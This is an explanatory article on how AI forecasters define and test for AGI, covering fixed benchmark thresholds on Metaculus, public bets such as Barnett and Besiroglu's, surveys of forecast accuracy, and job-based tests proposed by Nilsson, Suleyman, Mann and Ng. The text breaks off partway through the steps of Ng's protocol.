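# Tests for AGI in AI Forecasting: Fixed Benchmark Thresholds and Open-Ended Work

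## What an AGI test is and what forecasters need it for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, and therefore about what evidence would show that such a system exists. An AGI test is a procedure for deciding whether a system is AGI. It consists of an exam, a set of problems or a job, and a rule for what counts as a pass. Forecasters need a test because a prediction such as "AGI by 2035" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what has to happen by then.

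Without a shared test for AGI, two people can agree about the facts and still give dates fifteen years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will change the labour market. The review, produced for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. Language models drafted most of its prose, and the team checked it. Agreeing on a definition would not end the dispute, since the review also finds that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

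### How the meaning of the term moved

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper on how new technologies might set off arms races. He meant AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over almost any part of industrial or military work "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". He cared whether they could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and did not require them to be conscious or to resemble the brain.

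The name spread from a different source. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI. He thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. It also quotes the book's description of AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built. The description doesn't mention jobs, pay or a human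 level of skill.

The word "general" in AGI began as a protest against the direction of AI research. In the late 1990s, researchers were winning attention with specialised programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some of their colleagues felt the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else.

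Early goals for AI included physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics, grease a car and have a fight. Robots then proved slow to learn things people find easy, such as folding laundry or turning a doorknob. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once this became obvious. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Each change made AGI easier to test for, but the definition covered fewer abilities. A system that cannot make a bed fails Gubrud's definition in any operation that needs hands, but it may pass a definition limited to desk work.

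A second change is in the level of skill that the term "AGI" implies. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser distinguishes generality from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence. Agüera y Arcas himself defines it by generality, and by that definition he thinks language models reached AGI several years ago.

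### OpenAI's definition and its open words

In April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered OpenAI's new charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who wants to use this definition as a test first has to settle what at least three of its terms mean.

To apply the word "most", a tester has to choose what to count. Suppose an AI system does better than people at 60% of all the tasks that make up paid jobs, and those tasks account for 40% of wages. The system passes if the tester counts tasks but fails if the tester counts pay. Counting occupations could give another result, since a system may be able to do most of every job but not all of any job. The tester also has to decide whether "most" means a bare majority or something closer to all.

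The phrase "economically valuable" leaves open which work counts. Plumbing and nursing are valuable, so a literal reading requires robots, but many forecasters count only work done at a computer. Unpaid care of children or parents has value but no price. The mix of valuable work also changes over time. If AI makes translation almost free, translation shrinks as a share of the economy, and a system could score lower because it had succeeded. A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of work at some past date, but the list then leaves out new jobs people have taken up since.

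"Outperform" doesn't specify whom the system has to beat, or at what. The comparison could be with a typical worker or the best in the profession, and the definitions Sarma and colleagues collect include both. Their own working definition requires performance "at or above human level", so a tie is enough, though it would not satisfy the charter. The comparison could also be on quality alone, or on quality at a given price and speed. "Highly autonomous" is similarly unclear. A system that needs a person to check its work every hour may still be cheaper than an employee, but somebody has to decide whether it is autonomous enough to qualify.

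OpenAI has not closed these gaps. Its older page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses a different phrase, "generally smarter than humans", and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI. A mission statement can leave the term undefined, but a forecaster who adopts the charter's definition has to fill the gaps, and two forecasters who fill them differently are predicting different events.

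### Three jobs for one test

People want an AGI test for three purposes, and a test that serves one well can be nearly useless for another. A theorist wants it to capture what general intelligence is. A forecaster wants it to settle a question, so that people who disagreed beforehand accept the result. A government or a company wants a warning that large effects are near, early enough to act on.

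*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of a contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could come close to settling whether that condition had been met. But it does not measure general intelligence, since a company might earn the money from a narrow product with a huge market, and a general system that its makers gave away would fail. It would also give a late warning, because profits on that scale come after customers have put the systems to work. The companies dropped the AGI trigger in April 2026 and replaced it with fixed calendar dates, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

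The framework from Burnell and colleagues has nearly the opposite strengths. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This is useful for theory, but it does not yet give forecasters a way to settle a bet. The paper leaves open how to combine scores within a faculty, and Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system that beat 99% of the sample on all ten.

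Timing is the main difficulty in using an AGI test for warning. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when common products use it, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Some dangers, for instance in cybersecurity or biological research, may arrive before AGI on any definition, so a government that waits for a positive AGI test may wait too long. The RAND team therefore suggests narrower warning signs, such as an AI system that completes several-week software projects on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research.

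The early proposals for testing machines show the same trade-offs. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. That result is enough to settle a bet about this version of the game, but it did not resolve the disagreement about AGI. The coffee test, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It is easy to judge and tests how well a machine copes with an unfamiliar place, but it needs a robot, and a system confined to a computer could transform office work without passing it. Goertzel's robot-student test requires a machine to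 enrol at a university, attend the same classes as people and earn a degree. It tests a much wider range of abilities but takes years to produce a result.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a published set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. One might contain 200 faulty computer programs and score an AI system by the share it repairs. A fixed benchmark threshold is a score that forecasters choose in advance to mark a milestone, such as 90% on this set. They also need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer to a forecasting question. These might allow one attempt per program, set a closing date and require an independent laboratory to run the test. If a company announces 92% from its own trial with ten attempts per program, the answer under those criteria is still no.

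Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public predict events and are scored on accuracy, need conditions that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues at RAND note that writing such conditions narrows the definition of AGI, which makes it easier to meet. They therefore think that forecasts on these platforms probably lean towards earlier dates than those from surveys that ask about broader conceptions of AGI.

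A benchmark saturates when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If five systems repair between 196 and 199 of the 200 programs, the differences are weak evidence of which is better. According to the RAND team, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a threshold that looks distant when a forecaster sets it can become routine well before the question closes.

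Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers study traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. A system might repair the 200 programs because it is a good programmer, or because the solutions were in its training data. One check is to compare related tests. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together to some extent, and the pattern should distinguish them from tests of other abilities (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Such agreement is useful but limited evidence, since tests can share a flaw. Mitchell's objection to bar exams goes further, because a person who passes one can usually do various other things as well, but we cannot assume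 the same of a machine with the same score.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that repairs 140 programs by reading them might repair 180 if its harness lets it run the code. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for such a gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. The harness can have a large effect on scores. Huxiu reports that the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, differed by as much as 37 percentage points on the same problems through different interfaces.

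An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. The model may finish tasks of that length much faster than a person would, and it fails about half of them.

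### Four positions

Forecasters who favour fixed benchmark thresholds mainly want questions that can be settled. They accept a narrow target, such as a set score on a coding benchmark, because the target stays fixed and anyone can check whether a system has met it.

Others would test AI systems on open-ended digital work, which is computer-based work whose tasks, steps and standard of success nobody has fully specified beforehand. They think that much of a job is finding out what needs doing, and that a published list of tasks removes that part. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's proposal to test machines on ordinary human jobs is a precursor to this view.

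A third camp looks for the abilities needed to do the work. François Chollet, who designs tests of abstract reasoning, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills and solves problems that nobody designed or trained it for. Burnell and colleagues look for breadth across human faculties. So does *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scored GPT-5 at 57%.

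The remaining critics reject the idea of a single test. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of these abilities work against each other. If she is right, forecasters can't use any pass mark to determine that AGI has arrived, and the September 2026 claims that it had arrived depended on how people chose to define the term.

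Part of this disagreement is about purpose, which evidence cannot settle, but other parts are open to evidence. The four camps disagree about whether a benchmark stays meaningful after AI systems pass it, and whether success on it carries over to real software and research work. They also disagree about how far to trust AI systems' scores on paid projects, where people have to judge the results. Finally, they disagree about how much a general system must be able to learn after training. This requirement can shift the expected date of AGI by years, even between two forecasters who agree on everything else.

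## The case for fixed benchmark thresholds

People who favour fixed thresholds think that most predictions about AGI are too easy to defend when they turn out to be wrong. A forecaster who says that human-level AI will arrive within ten years can decide in year ten that it has arrived, or that it nearly has. It is much harder to reinterpret a prediction that an AI system will score 90% on a named set of problems by a named date, because anyone can easily check the score, and 90% still means what it did when the prediction was made.

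Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks commentators should bet on their public claims or retract them. Writing on Econlib, he reported that he had won all twenty of his bets that had come due. He argues that one win could be luck, but a long run of wins is evidence of good judgement. Forecasters can build such a record on AI only if the questions settle cleanly and fairly often.

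Thresholds also give people with different theories something to bet on. Barnett and Besiroglu chose mostly benchmarks for this reason in their 2022 post *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Some people expect AI to change the economy gradually on the way to AGI, while others expect almost no economic effect until a sudden jump. Both groups expect test scores to rise first, so a bet on scores favours neither theory, whereas a bet on economic growth would. Strangers who share a threshold also don't have to negotiate a definition. *A bet for Samo Burja* offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and uses a Metaculus question to settle the bet.

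Looser predictions are harder to grade. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews predictions about AI agents' abilities and marks one "unclear": whether agents can plan a child's birthday party from start to finish. Perhaps they can, but only with more setup and spending than the party is worth. If the prediction had included a threshold with a fixed budget and harness, the forecaster could have reached a verdict.

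### Two questions on Metaculus

Two long-running Metaculus questions define general AI by a list of thresholds, and each has drawn well over a thousand forecasters. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. An early version of its text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives the aim as a definition tied to established benchmarks, with a somewhat lower bar than full parity with people. Matthew Barnett, who made the 2022 bet offer with Tamay Besiroglu, wrote the harder question, on the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies that question to a prediction market site and includes its full criteria.

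| Ability | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust Winograd-type test, such as WinoGrande | At least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in the MMLU question set |
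| Mathematics or coding | 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, working from page images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS coding benchmark, counting only the system's first answer |
| Acting in an environment | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people |

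A typical college-educated person could easily meet every criterion for weakly general AI. The criteria for the first general AI system need only be things that some people can do.

Metaculus resolves each question only as a whole, so whether a model has met a single criterion has to be judged from public results. The clearest pass is on SAT mathematics. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its GPT-4 model had scored 700 out of 800, above the 2016 75th percentile of 600. But GPT-4 may not have met the limit on training data. A model trained on much of the public web has probably been trained on more than ten SAT papers, and people outside OpenAI cannot count them.

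Winograd-type tests require working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, just below the threshold. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so they have probably met this criterion as well.

The Turing test is more open to dispute. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, offered a silver medal for a program whose typed conversation judges could not tell from a person's. Nobody won the medal, and the contest last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) stayed open for only about a month. Forecasters therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as a test "of the type". GPT-4.5's result in the Jones and Bergen study may qualify, or the five-minute conversations may have been too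 short and too gentle. The post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail.

Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for a different reason. The player must cross long stretches without scoring, so a program that learns by trial and error gets very little feedback. A harder version, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), limits play to 30 minutes and was still open in late 2025. No developer appears to have claimed that a general system has passed the 100-hour version.

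The harder question has a similar mix. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and later models have passed 90%. But the criterion also requires 75% in every subject, which can't be confirmed from an average. The coding criterion is less informative than it looks because incorrect programs can pass all of the tests in APPS, as Barnett later learned. There is no accepted demonstration of a system passing the two-hour Turing test or assembling the model car.

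Neither question appears to have resolved, since Metaculus still listed live forecasts for both in late July 2026, with median dates in 2028 and 2032. Either could resolve without a public test, because the rules for both also accept a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria. If people dispute the result on weakly general AI, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The individual scores are hard to reinterpret, but the decision to count them as AGI still depends partly on trust.

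### One system, every criterion

Both questions require a single "unified" system to meet all four criteria. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees while playing the game. A developer cannot meet the criteria by bundling a chess-style game player with a separate chatbot.

This rule can push the expected date back a long way. Suppose a question has two independent criteria, and an AI system has a 50% chance of meeting each by 2030. The chance of meeting both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. With four such criteria, it is about 6%. A forecaster who gives each criterion a 50% chance by 2030 should then expect the question to resolve well after 2030.

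Real criteria are correlated, because a better model tends to improve at many things together. If our two criteria were always met together, the chance of meeting both would be 50%. The right figure is probably between 25% and 50%, and a forecaster has to estimate where.

Uneven difficulty among the criteria matters more. If a system has a 95% chance of meeting each of three criteria and a 30% chance of meeting the fourth, its chance of meeting all four is about 26%, again assuming independence. Making the three easy criteria certain raises this only to 30%. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the hardest criterion, and the question resolves when the last one is met. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule, so progress in conversation or mathematics would not have changed that bet.

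The slowest criterion may also be slow because nobody is trying to meet it. A company has little commercial reason to check whether its best model can learn an old video game in under 100 hours, so the question could stay open after a capable system exists. Some forecasters still defend the game, with good reason, because it is the only one of the four criteria that requires a system to learn a new skill from limited experience. The other three are a conversation and two written exams.

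### Money on the line

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this far too high and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They listed seven milestones:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
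- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a training run of more than 10^30 operations, or one on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices
- a robot that reliably unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed
- a self-driving Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

They offered two bets that no more than one of these would happen, one by the start of 2026 at even odds and the other by the start of 2030 at three to one in their favour. One person accepted the first bet, staking $500 against their $500, and another accepted the second, staking $1,500 against their $500.

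Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. By 2025 the benchmark and mathematics items appeared to have been met, but the dishwasher robot and the Tesla target had not.

A Metaculus question requires every criterion to be met, but any two of the seven milestones were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the bet. If the milestones were independent and each had a 50% chance, at least two would happen about 94% of the time. To break even on the 2026 bet, the pair needed the average chance to be no higher than roughly 23%, so their claim was stronger than it may have seemed when they wrote the list.

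Barnett's own review of the bet is harsh. He had assumed MATH was difficult without reading the problems, partly because the best score when he made the offer was 6.9%. When he read them, he estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation, and he realised that the 6.9% came from GPT-2, a small and already old model. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a score of 80% was less impressive than he had assumed. Training compute was doubling every six months, and that trend alone would have met the compute milestone if it had continued. He still thought they had been right about the dishwasher.

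The thresholds did what their supporters want in one respect. Barnett could see within a year that he was wrong, and he could say which assumptions had failed. But the bet settled little about AGI. Barnett had said beforehand that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a large economic effect, and he still saw one after he lost. He moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader argued that he should have moved it to between 2025 and 2029, since he had offered the bet to test exactly that claim.

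The small number of takers was also weak evidence about what people believed. The odds were three to one in the offerers' favour, so a taker needed to be at least 75% confident to break even. The post that provoked the bet had claimed a probability of only a little over 30%, so someone could fully agree with it and still sensibly refuse. People who expect a catastrophe also have little reason to lock up money until 2030.

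Barnett bet Caplan, a professor, that an AI system would do well on Caplan's own exams. ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A-minus on at least five. Because Caplan grades the exams himself, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one.

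About three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm. Caplan reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year and a B in three years. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had graded the model separately and also given it an A, though not by a wide margin. He was not yet sure that it could win the bet.

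Caplan first suspected that the exam had leaked into the training data through his blog. A different exam, from autumn 2023, was a better check. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that the model scored 74 points on it, where 50 earned an A. After the first A, Caplan admitted that base rates had misled him, but he put his chance of winning by luck at 10 to 15% and did not concede. The terms leave the bet open until 2029.

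Readers of the original offer had already questioned the target. One objected that passing exams has no economic use except to students who want to cheat, and suggested betting on marketing copy or television scripts instead. Those tasks are closer to paid work, but someone would have to judge the results, and Caplan and Barnett needed an appeals procedure even for an exam with a marking scheme.

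### How forecasts of scores turned out

Surveys give a broader record than a few bets. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the answers of 421 people who predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when forecasters answered | Median forecast | Result |
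|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, particularly on FrontierMath, where the starting score was 2%. Timing helped, because OpenAI's o3 model raised three of the starting scores during the survey, and FrontierMath rose to 24%. The large miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

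The same people were less accurate in forecasting effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They could extrapolate from past trends when forecasting benchmark results, but had less information to use for these other forecasts.

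Experts on another panel were much too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming competitions. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, the best model solved none of the hard problems at first. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long passages).

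The LiveCodeBench Pro miss looks smaller given that, as one reader commented, the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the 14% forecast meant about two. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The experts were still wrong about the score, but a gap of three problems is too small to show precisely how badly they misjudged AI progress.

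This record gives some support to fixed thresholds. The median expert's forecasts were too low on four benchmarks, but the errors showed up soon enough for people to learn from them. The panel also disagreed widely. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Once the results are in, readers can see which forecasters to trust on the next question about scores.

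Benchmark forecasts may not help readers judge whom to trust about AGI. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two forecasters may agree that scores will rise fast but disagree about what high scores mean. Its example is Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several more decades. A benchmark result can settle such a dispute only if both forecasters accept in advance that the benchmark stands for AGI.

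### The title and the fine print

A common objection to the Metaculus questions is that forecasters respond to the title without reading the conditions. The weakly general question was first titled "Artificial General Intelligence", and anyone who repeated its median date as a forecast of AGI was reporting a forecast about a chatbot contest, two exams and a video game. Nobody knows how many of the forecasters had read those conditions. Some users of the site say that regulars do study them, but even then, people who see the published date assume that "AGI" means what they mean by it.

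Surveys can go wrong in the same way. A Forecasting Research Institute report on its expert panel gave 23% as the probability of a scenario with rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of their fellow panellists would later say that this scenario was the closest match. The institute changed the wording after readers complained, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

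Supporters of thresholds reply that better drafting would fix the problem. Metaculus at least warned readers by renaming the easier question "weakly general AI". Barnett's harder question closed some of the gaps in the criteria, but the creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities, might still satisfy it. Traders on that market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, although there were only seven of them. The creator will resolve the market based on whether he or she feels comfortable calling the system that meets the criteria AGI.

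Barnett came to regard his criteria as out of date and wrote a stricter question built on one demanding Turing test. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and the people competing against the machine to seem human must all have expert knowledge of current AI and the ways it fails, and must all try to make the machine lose. The system passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human competitors. With five human competitors, it would pass if half of the judges each picked a human as the most likely machine.

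These conditions address most complaints about short and gentle Turing tests, and a forecaster who reads them knows fairly exactly what has to happen. Someone who reads only the title won't see them. They also make the test much harder to run, because someone has to recruit a room of AI experts for hours, and Metaculus administrators then have to judge whether the test was well designed and whether anyone cheated. Barnett's version is probably closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it is expensive and relies on the administrators' judgement, two problems that fixed thresholds were supposed to avoid.

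## The case for tests of open-ended digital work

Supporters of open-ended tests accept those drawbacks because they want a test that resembles a job. Developers can train a system for any list of tasks they know in advance, even without cheating. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that AI teams end up tuning their models to published test sets, at least indirectly. If a company builds twenty versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest on a coding benchmark, the benchmark has shaped the product even if none of its answers were in the training data.

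A list also leaves out much of what a worker does. A new employer might tell a bookkeeper only that the accounts are a mess and the bank is coming on Friday. She would have to find out what the bank will ask for, learn the firm's odd filing system and persuade a colleague to hand over his receipts. Along the way she might find an unpaid tax bill that nobody had mentioned. A benchmark could include a question about the bill, but the question would reveal that the bill exists, and discovering that is the hardest part. Fletcher and Khan (2026) say in *Pathways to AGI* that benchmarks usually measure competence in "closed worlds". They think human intelligence shows most clearly when goals conflict, information is partial and nobody has had time to prepare.

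Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, had already turned similar ideas into requirements. The system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events, other agents affect how well it does, and it must learn as it goes and take on new tasks without a programmer rebuilding it. Their example of a system that fails the last requirement was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Moving Watson to call-centre support would have taken so much reprogramming that they compared it to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task. Language models have weakened this example, because a developer can give one a new job by writing instructions, but the requirement to keep learning on the job is harder to meet.

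### Four protocols

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed testing machines on human jobs. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, have since promoted tests based on business and hiring. Ng proposed his own test at the start of 2026.

| Test | Who picks the work | How long it lasts | Who judges | What counts as a pass |
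|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | The tester, from a list of ordinary jobs | Not fixed | Not fixed; the work must be acceptable | No single mark; progress is the fraction of jobs machines can do |
| Suleyman's "modern Turing test" | The AI system, which has to find a product to sell | No period in his 2026 wording | Customers, through what they buy | $100,000 becomes $1 million |
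| Economic Turing test | An employer | One or three months | The employer, who does not know that the worker is a machine | The employer decides to hire it |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | A judge, who keeps the work secret | Several days | Not fixed, beyond a comparison with people | The system works as well as a skilled person |

Nilsson took his jobs from a public employment list. His *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) reports that the list has more than 1,500 jobs and shows a sample of 22, including paralegal, proofreader, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all of them. He answered, in a passage reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, that human-level AI could hardly mean anything less, since people already do all of these jobs. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that Nilsson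 cared whether a machine could do useful things, while Turing's game rewards a machine for passing as a person.

The fraction of jobs that AI can do does not by itself show generality. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, imagines companies replacing every job one at a time, each with its own specialised system. He says this would be impressive but would not show generality. Nilsson had a similar worry, and wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs. A tester who follows Nilsson should therefore count only the jobs that the same system can learn.

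*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests making the test practical with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each. No human could pass them all, but a machine that learns fast and doesn't need sleep might. The exams would make scoring easier, but developers could train for them, as they can for other fixed benchmarks. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also warns, in a chapter for the OECD, that exams written for people may give misleading results when machines take them.

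Suleyman's test requires an AI system to research a business opportunity, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the product online. According to Fortune (2023), he told Bloomberg that the Turing test doesn't show whether a system can plan. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021) describes an earlier Business Creation test, which also required the system to create a successful start-up. Suleyman's version specifies how much money the system must make, so financial records could show whether it passed, without an examiner's judgment.

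But a profit can come from luck. A program with no intelligence could turn $100,000 into $1 million one time in ten by placing a single fair bet that pays ten times the stake. If a company secretly let fifty copies of the program place such bets, it would expect about five successes and could publish just one of them. Three successes in three runs announced in advance would be much better evidence, since luck alone would produce them one time in a thousand. The deadline also matters, because an investment fund that grows by 7% a year reaches the target after about 34 years. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that by this measure most people aren't intelligent either.

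That objection counts against using the test as a minimum for AGI, but Suleyman doesn't present it that way. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes an account of his proposal in which success shows "artificial capable intelligence", meaning that a program can set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he restated the test in January 2026 as a milestone on the way to AGI and added that the system must make the money legally.

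Mann's test uses an employer's hiring decision instead of a profit. In *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast interview transcript, he describes an employer who takes on a contractor for a trial of one or three months and then decides whether to hire. If the employer chooses to hire and the contractor turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann, who says he did not invent the test, would repeat it over a basket of jobs, weighted by money. He calls a system that passes for half of the basket transformative AI, a term he prefers to AGI. Weighting by money settles one of the questions that OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" leaves open. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, Mann thinks AGI by this test is likely in 2027 or 2028.

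### Ng's test, step by step

Ng wants to test the popular idea of AGI, a computer that can do most or all knowledge work. His protocol has five steps:

1. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance.
2. The subject, which is either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom. Everything happens through this computer, as it would for a remote worker without a webcam.
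3. The subject goes through a period of training for the job.
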